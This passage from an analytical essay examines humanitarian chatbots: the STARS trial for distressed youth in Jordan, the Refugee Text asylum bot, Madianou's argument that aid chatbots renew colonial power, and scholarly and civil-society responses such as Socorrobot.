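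That larger trial, reported in Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues' *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (2026), compared STARS with enhanced usual care among 344 people. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of a guided mental health chatbot for youth living in Jordan* (2023), participants had to be 18 to 21 years old, have at least moderate distress and have access to a device, which could be one at a participating centre. People at imminent risk of suicide were excluded and given information about services. The control group received basic facts about depression and anxiety and a list of organisations that could help. WHO's ethics committee approved the study before it began.

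Three months after treatment, the STARS group reported a greater fall in both anxiety and depression than the control group. The effect sizes were 0.70 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.61 for depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average STARS participant did better on anxiety than about three-quarters of the control group. People with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the rest. According to *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*, a summary by Elrha, the charity that funded the research, there were no reports of adverse events.

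Dropout was moderate for a digital programme. Participants completed 7.4 of the ten lessons on average, and two-thirds finished at least seven. Some also missed later assessments, but the results held up when the researchers allowed for this, according to eMHIC's *Guided Chatbot Intervention Reduces Anxiety and Depression Among Young People in Jordan*. Use outside a supervised trial may be lower. Klapow, Zinser and colleagues studied a parenting bot in three countries and warn in *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* that enrolment figures can greatly overstate how many people get access.

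### How far the trial answers Madianou

STARS shows that a bot with a fixed script can be part of effective psychological help in a setting much like Lebanon. It is also relevant to Madianou's cultural argument, because designers can put local knowledge into the script in advance. WHO consulted young people in several countries and adapted the programme for Jordan, with fictional characters who face unemployment, family conflict and pressure at school. The adaptation was not perfect. Dardas and colleagues interviewed 21 people involved in the trial, including eight users. One who had finished the programme said, "I hope that the chatbot could talk more like us," and others noticed grammatical mistakes.

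The trial cannot show how well the bot works alone, because the control group had neither the chatbot nor the calls. Part of the benefit may have come from 75 minutes on the phone with a sympathetic person. Users spoke warmly of the calls, and some wanted longer ones. They trusted the helpers because the helpers were easy to relate to and did not judge. Several people also valued the bot's privacy, much as Ahmad had in 2016, though sharing a phone with family limited that privacy.

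On this evidence, Madianou is right that a therapy bot should have human support, but the people providing it need not all be psychotherapists. The workload is also manageable in theory. A helper who spent 25 hours a week on 15-minute calls could support 100 users at a time. That estimate leaves out training, missed calls and supervision, and the helpers wanted regular supervision because some conversations were distressing. One of Dardas and colleagues' interviewees said that cuts in American aid had already forced their organisation to reduce its staff.

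The headline results combine all the trial's Jordanian and Syrian participants, so they do not show how much refugees gained. They provide no evidence about children, older adults or people in immediate danger of suicide, and they cannot be used to support Karim, which had a different design and no documented helpers.

STARS undermines any blanket objection to testing chatbots on people in poor or crisis-hit places. Researchers in Sydney and Geneva helped run this experiment on young people in Jordan, and without it nobody would know whether the programme worked there. A start-up looking for customers has little reason to be as patient as this project, which took four years and a grant of £676,799, according to Elrha. WHO is running a second trial in Lithuania before it decides whether to release the programme.

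### Therapy bots that compose their own answers

STARS avoids generative AI to keep its replies predictable. Trials elsewhere suggest that less constrained chatbots can help too. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* discusses a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues that found a fully generative chatbot effective. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that university students who used a conversational AI programme had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy.

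Bots that compose their own answers have not clearly outperformed scripted ones. A meta-analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found an average effect on anxiety of 0.33 for rule-based bots and 0.16 for AI-based ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Effects were somewhat larger in trials where the control group got no active treatment, which is a reason to expect an effect smaller than 0.70 if STARS were tested against a stronger comparison.

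Little of this research took place where aid agencies work. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of chatbots for young people, found no study that focused on a low-resource setting. The evidence on harm is even weaker. When Psychiatric Times (2025) collected reports of chatbots' adverse effects, nobody had monitored these effects systematically.

The Kenya Red Cross is already deploying an AI mental health bot, Chat Care. In Elrha's *Evidence from the frontline*, a podcast made with the Red Cross, the hosts urge caution and mention Karim alongside lawsuits over generative chatbots and people at risk of suicide. Their source for Karim is Madianou's article, which documents no injury to any user. The hosts suggest using AI to train and supervise staff, with no direct contact between the AI and vulnerable people. If it worked, this could ease the shortage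 of supervision that the STARS helpers described.

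## Refugee Text, the colonial argument and the scholarly response

The chatbot Karim brought its company worldwide press coverage after a pilot with 60 people. Madianou finds a similar gap between reputation and use in Refugee Text, a chatbot that gave refugees in Europe information about asylum. She uses it to explain why weak chatbots can still matter, as part of her claim that they renew colonial relations.

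### A chatbot in a museum

Ciarán Duffy and two fellow graduate students in Copenhagen started Refugee Text in January 2016. They had noticed that refugees relied on each other for information, and that advice that was right for one person could be wrong for another. Their scripted chatbot worked by SMS and Facebook Messenger. Users chose English or Arabic, answered questions about their age, family and location by sending numbers, and received information that matched their answers, according to The Journal's *This Irish man is trying to help refugees overcome a major information*.

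The largest campaign covered the early stages of asylum in Germany, Denmark and Sweden. In Refugees Deeply's *Artificial Intelligence and the Refugee Crisis* (2016), Duffy explains that three legal advisers each took responsibility for one country's information. The bot told people how to prepare for their first interview and referred them to an organisation that gave free legal advice in person. The advisers and the referral made this a better arrangement than CHITCHAT's, where nobody seems to have been checking the dates and the menu didn't lead to a member of staff.

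Madianou writes that take-up of Refugee Text "appears to be very minimal", though she gives no figures. By November 2016 the founders had spent their start-up money and were crowdfunding a launch in Greece. Duffy told Refugees Deeply that aid organisations found it hard to adopt new ideas in a crisis, "especially when the benefits are mostly theoretical".

Duffy also promoted Refugee Text to those organisations as a source of statistics on who was using the service and what they asked for, and noted that donors were keen to have such information. Madianou does not use this interview, but it supports her claim about audit trails more directly than anything she reports about WFP, because it shows a developer offering a chatbot partly as a source of reports to donors. It does not show that any agency wanted the chatbot for that reason, and Duffy added that the same figures could help agencies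 decide where to spend their money.

London's Design Museum nevertheless chose Refugee Text as one of 62 nominees for its Beazley Designs of the Year, in the same category as Pokémon Go. The exhibition ran from October 2017 to January 2018, according to It's Nice That's *Designs of the Year 2017 shortlist includes Wolfgang Tillmans’ Remain campaign* (2017). The museum's entry, *Refugee Text*, describes a service that offers verified information "on demand to any refugee with a phone", but it includes no evidence of how many refugees had used the service.

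### The canoe board

Madianou uses the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea of the "enchantment of technology" to explain how a little-used bot could win this recognition. In Gell's example, Trobriand Islanders in the Pacific sail out to trade for shells and necklaces in canoes with intricately carved prow boards. The carving is meant to dazzle their trading partners into giving up more valuable goods than they otherwise would. The partners don't see the work that produced the board, so they credit its owners with magical power.

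Madianou argues that software has a similar effect because people cannot see how it works. A museum visitor who sees a phone answering refugees' questions does not see the script or the people who wrote it. The visitor may then think the bot is more powerful than it is, which gives its owner some prestige. On this account, a chatbot can strengthen an aid agency or a company without doing much for refugees.

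The comparison with the prow board is illuminating but fits Refugee Text imperfectly. The board is a real feat of carving, whereas Refugee Text sent out messages that people had written in advance. The most important hidden work was legal advice and translation.

The audiences also differ. The board affects the trading partners, whereas the exhibition affected visitors in London, and the refugees who were supposed to use the bot mostly seem to have ignored it. Any power over refugees would have had to come indirectly, through money or authority that the designers gained from their admirers. Madianou calls the developers "the clear winners" and contrasts them with refugees stuck in camps in Greece and Italy, but she does not show that the developers gained anything beyond visibility.

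Aid agencies were also harder to enchant than Gell's theory might suggest. Duffy struggled to persuade them, and UNHCR dropped its own bot after testing it. The theory explains the press coverage and the museum nomination well, but is less good at explaining what organisations do after trying the product.

### The colonial argument

Madianou's broader argument is that humanitarian chatbots reproduce the coloniality of power, the Western dominance that outlasted colonial rule. She gives several reasons:

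- People far from the camps design the bots, without refugees. One of WFP's early bots took shape at a hackathon in New York in January 2017, which the data company Nielsen organised. Madianou saw no refugees at the hackathons she attended, and many of her interviewees described such events as mostly white and male.
- Organisations in the global North lead the field. Madianou cites a survey of 49 AI applications in the aid sector, all of them led from there.
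- Some bots exclude people by language. CHITCHAT worked only in English in Kakuma, where many refugees speak Dinka, Kiswahili or Somali.
- Agencies build in a Western idea of accountability, which may mean little to the people who are supposed to hold them to account.
- Companies gain from testing products on refugees, as she argues about Karim.

Madianou concludes that the chatbots carry their designers' values into places that are often former colonies, and add to the authority of the people who already make the decisions. She also places them in a longer history of imperial governments counting and classifying their subjects to control them. British officials in India developed an early form of biometrics for that purpose.

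The evidence on who designs the bots is fairly strong, although Madianou only presumes that everyone at the New York event lived in a big, rich city. Refugees in Rome, Kenya and Nigeria tried later versions and asked for changes, but by then WFP had already decided to build a chatbot. Madianou wants people to question that kind of decision.

The figure of 49 is much weaker support because it is not a count of chatbots. Her note for it points to a catalogue of predictive models, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Creating a 4W for predictive models* describes as covering forecasts of events such as drought, floods, food shortages, displacement and conflict. Hernandez and Roberts (2020), in *Predictive analytics in humanitarian action*, also mapped 49 projects, and those too were predictive. The figure may still be evidence of who leads humanitarian forecasting.

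WFP defended its use of English in the Kenyan pilot by saying that most of the intended users already spoke it. Madianou answers that this left out older people, who also had more trouble getting online. Her criticism of the pilot is fair, but it does not apply to all of WFP's bots. As she notes, the agency translated Agrochatea, its crop-price bot in Peru.

The claim about accountability draws on the Philippines, where a debt of gratitude kept people from criticising agencies in public. Yet Dolores and Gloria, who texted the hotlines after the typhoon, both wanted an agency to hear why its rules had treated them unfairly. They seem to have been familiar with the idea that powerful organisations should explain themselves, but the agencies' version of it, a short comment on an existing project, suited them badly. Some people also kept quiet because they feared losing aid, which needs no cultural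 explanation.

Refugee Text fits the geographical part of Madianou's argument worst. Her conclusion rests partly on chatbots being designed in the global North and used in the South, but this one was designed in Copenhagen for people seeking asylum in northern Europe. Advisers who knew the Danish or German asylum system were the experts its users needed. The refugees still had far less power than the states deciding their cases, but this serious inequality did not come from designers being ignorant of a distant place.

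### Colonial relation or bad design?

Some of these faults look correctable, since an agency can translate a menu, invite refugees to a design workshop and add a button for complaints. The IFRC report recommends designing chatbots with communities, local aid organisations and local technologists. It also shows that handling language can take more than translating a menu. Staff on a WFP-led telecommunications service, which ran a chatbot in Libya and adapted it for other countries, found it difficult to reuse a language model even within one language because dialects differed so much.

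One way to distinguish bad design from an unequal relation between agencies and refugees is to ask what an agency would have to give up to fix the problem. Translating a chatbot costs money but leaves the agency in charge. The agency would lose some control if refugees could decide whether to have a chatbot, what it should cover and when to shut it down. If Madianou is right, agencies will make changes like translation much more readily than changes that give refugees this control. Her cases are consistent with that, but she does not document an agency refusing to share control when refugees asked for it.

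Even a refusal would not by itself show that the relation was colonial. A government in the global South could run a bot that gave its own citizens no way to complain, and be just as unaccountable to them. Madianou shows convincingly that agencies and companies hold most of the power over these bots, but her case for calling that power colonial depends more on the history of aid and of classification than on what she found in the chatbots. That history is relevant because it helps explain why so many agencies have their headquarters in Europe and North America. It does not establish how much of a given bot's failure comes from colonial legacies and how much from a small budget or a neglected pilot.

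Building on the work of the geographer Louise Amoore, Madianou concludes that all AI "can potentially be harmful". Taken literally, this is a weak claim, since a leaflet with the wrong date can be harmful too. It is useful against anyone who thinks a charitable purpose makes a project safe, but it doesn't help an agency choose between CHITCHAT, a better-staffed telephone line and a chatbot with a counsellor behind it. Her evidence is more helpful for that choice because it points to particular faults that only some bots have.

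### How other researchers have used the article

Shreyasha Paudel's 2022 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, brought the article to a wider audience. Paudel, a computer-vision researcher who trained in North America and was working in Nepal, called the article "much needed" and wrote that its claims reflected many of her own experiences. Her response gives the article some independent support from someone who knows both settings, though she does not describe those experiences.

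Paudel's retelling changes some of Madianou's claims. It places Karim in refugee camps in Syria, but the chatbot was for Syrians in Lebanon. Paudel calls cost-cutting an "unstated motive", whereas Madianou writes that the agencies openly acknowledged it. Paudel also refers to "examples" of chatbots giving wrong or outdated information, but Madianou's article documents only one, the old payment date from CHITCHAT.

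The philosophers Pozzi and De Proost (2024) make the most substantial use of the article in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*. They take Karim as their main case and argue that it risked "participatory injustice", a term based on Christopher Hookway's work. In Hookway's example, a teacher answers students' requests for information but ignores a question that a student means as a contribution to the discussion. The student can receive knowledge but cannot help to produce it. Pozzi and De Proost argue that therapy requires patients to help produce knowledge, because they have to question their own beliefs and form new ones. A chatbot with preset categories may be unable to accommodate what a Syrian refugee is trying to work out. In their view, a shortage of therapists does not justify creating this new injustice.

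Their evidence that Karim did this is weak. They quote one of Madianou's interviewees, who complained that all chatbots are about "pushing information out", but that person was talking about information bots and gave Refugee Text as the example. Their claim that Karim ran without trained professionals also comes from Madianou, so it is not independent confirmation. The trial of STARS in Jordan suggests that people can benefit from a programme whose content they cannot change, at least when a human helper also calls them.

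Pozzi and De Proost cite a report by Field Innovation Team, X2AI's partner, which says that Karim had trouble with the variety of Arabic dialects and that the project hired Syrians to put the text into the dialect of Damascus. The makers therefore did more than run an English script through a translation program. This falls short of the deep cultural knowledge Madianou calls for, but it makes it less accurate to describe Karim as designed entirely from afar.

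The two philosophers also differ from Madianou about the remedy. They propose that designers build chatbots around the aim of enabling users to take part in producing knowledge. Their proposal assumes that better design could remove at least some of the harm, whereas Madianou puts more weight on who owns the technology.

Pikoulis (2023) cites the article only for the number of people in need of aid and the number displaced, in a passage on the opportunities that AI offers the sector. A citation count would include this use alongside Pozzi and De Proost's, so it would be a poor measure of how many researchers accept Madianou's critique.

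### The book and its reviewers

Madianou makes a stronger claim in her 2024 book, *Technocolonialism*, than in the article. In a December 2024 lecture on the book, she argued that biometrics and chatbots "engender new forms of violence". The book also draws on broader evidence, including interviews with refugees as well as aid workers and engineers, according to York (2026), in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*. This partly fills the article's largest gap.

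York, who has worked on digital rights, calls the book "a landmark contribution". She finds it especially persuasive on how refugees use digital networks to find their way and keep in touch with family, while others use the same networks to watch and profile them. She thinks the book gives organisations piloting biometrics or AI in camps a reason to stop some experiments altogether.

York's main reservation concerns resistance. Madianou has a chapter on the quiet ways people resist aid technologies, such as not complying or finding workarounds. York finds that it comes late and remains "somewhat underdeveloped", and that the book leaves little room for alternatives that refugees and migrants have created themselves. She accepts that this fits Madianou's purpose of explaining how a system of domination keeps going.

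The same reservation applies to the chatbot article. Few people in the typhoon study used a feedback channel, and few refugees seem to have used Refugee Text. Some of those who did not may never have heard of these services, but others may have judged them useless and sought help elsewhere. If so, they were less passive than the article implies, and the bots had less power over them.

Another reviewer, Payberah (2026), finds little in the book on how to redesign or govern the systems. An aid worker who accepted the whole critique might still not know what to do with a chatbot that people already rely on.

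Madianou has since replied to reviews of the book in an essay, *After technocolonialism*. According to its abstract, the essay discusses four themes: whether the concept applies outside humanitarian settings, the role of capitalism, how resistance relates to activism, and how to imagine alternative futures. The title refers to an "urgent need" for a future without technocolonialism. At least two of the themes overlap with York's reservations.

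Madianou has also begun to discuss what a better approach might involve. In the abstract of a later keynote, *Resisting Technocolonialism*, she starts from practices of resistance and proposes rethinking "technologies for social justice" through participatory action research, in which the people affected help carry out the research. This brings her closer to the critics who wanted her to say more about alternatives.

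### Chatbots made by civil society

Some alternatives already existed. In *Civil Society Chatbots*, Toupin (2024) listed 48 bots that non-profits, activists and artists made for social, political or cultural purposes. She does not cite Madianou, and most of the bots have nothing to do with emergency aid. But the list includes scripted chatbots that are technically similar to the ones Madianou criticises and have different owners.

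Socorrobot, which helps families in Mexico report a missing person, is the closest to a humanitarian service. Three Mexican organisations launched it on WhatsApp in 2022 because too few people knew the official procedure and had time to explain it. They worked on it as volunteers for a year and a half. They interviewed lawyers, relatives of the disappeared and the national search commission, and filed requests for official information. They then tested the order and tone of the conversation with families of the disappeared and made changes in response. To protect the families, they collected as little data as possible.

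At first, the families said they would never use a robot. One of the makers told Toupin that the families changed their minds once they saw what it could do, and passed it on to others with little publicity. The families also found uses that the makers had not planned, such as starting conversations about disappearances in their communities.

Socorrobot mostly gives out information. Madianou's interviewee complained about this in Refugee Text, but it seems to be what people wanted from Socorrobot. The makers and users shared a country and a language, and the bot helped families make a demand on the state. It still depended partly on the global North, since it ran on an American company's app and the Canadian embassy paid for an update.

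The Brazilian feminist chatbot BetaBot shows that automation need not cut users off from decision-makers. It told people about a bill that would have made abortion illegal and automatically emailed their objections to members of parliament, though it could not make them listen. CHITCHAT's menu in Kenya, by contrast, had no place for a complaint.

Other bots on the list show the limits of consultation. To develop rAInbow, the British social enterprise AI for Good UK worked with a South African non-profit, which held discussions with hundreds of survivors of gender-based violence. The makers had planned a tool for reporting violence, but the survivors led them to build one that helped people recognise an abusive relationship. Madianou finds this sort of influence missing in New York hackathons, yet it happened in a project labelled "AI for good". The bot later disappeared from Messenger, and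 hackers took over its web page. In India, the makers of SnehAI, a sexual-health bot, consulted 84 teenagers and 19 adults. A later study found that 93 percent of its users were young men, some of whom sent it violent questions about women.

Toupin's study cannot show how often community-led chatbots succeed. She found many of them by searching for terms such as "feminist chatbot", which favours politically committed projects, and two of the bots are her own. Her six interviews were with people involved in making the bots, so the account of the families' enthusiasm comes from someone who helped build Socorrobot. She gives no usage figures for that bot.

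One well-documented counterexample is still enough to answer a claim that chatbots as such renew colonial relations. It is less of a problem for Madianou's argument about power, which implies that results should be better when the people affected have more say. Aid agencies would find the example difficult to apply, because Socorrobot's users could ignore it without losing anything they depended on. Refugees in Kakuma depend on WFP for food, and would still do so if they had helped to design the chatbot.
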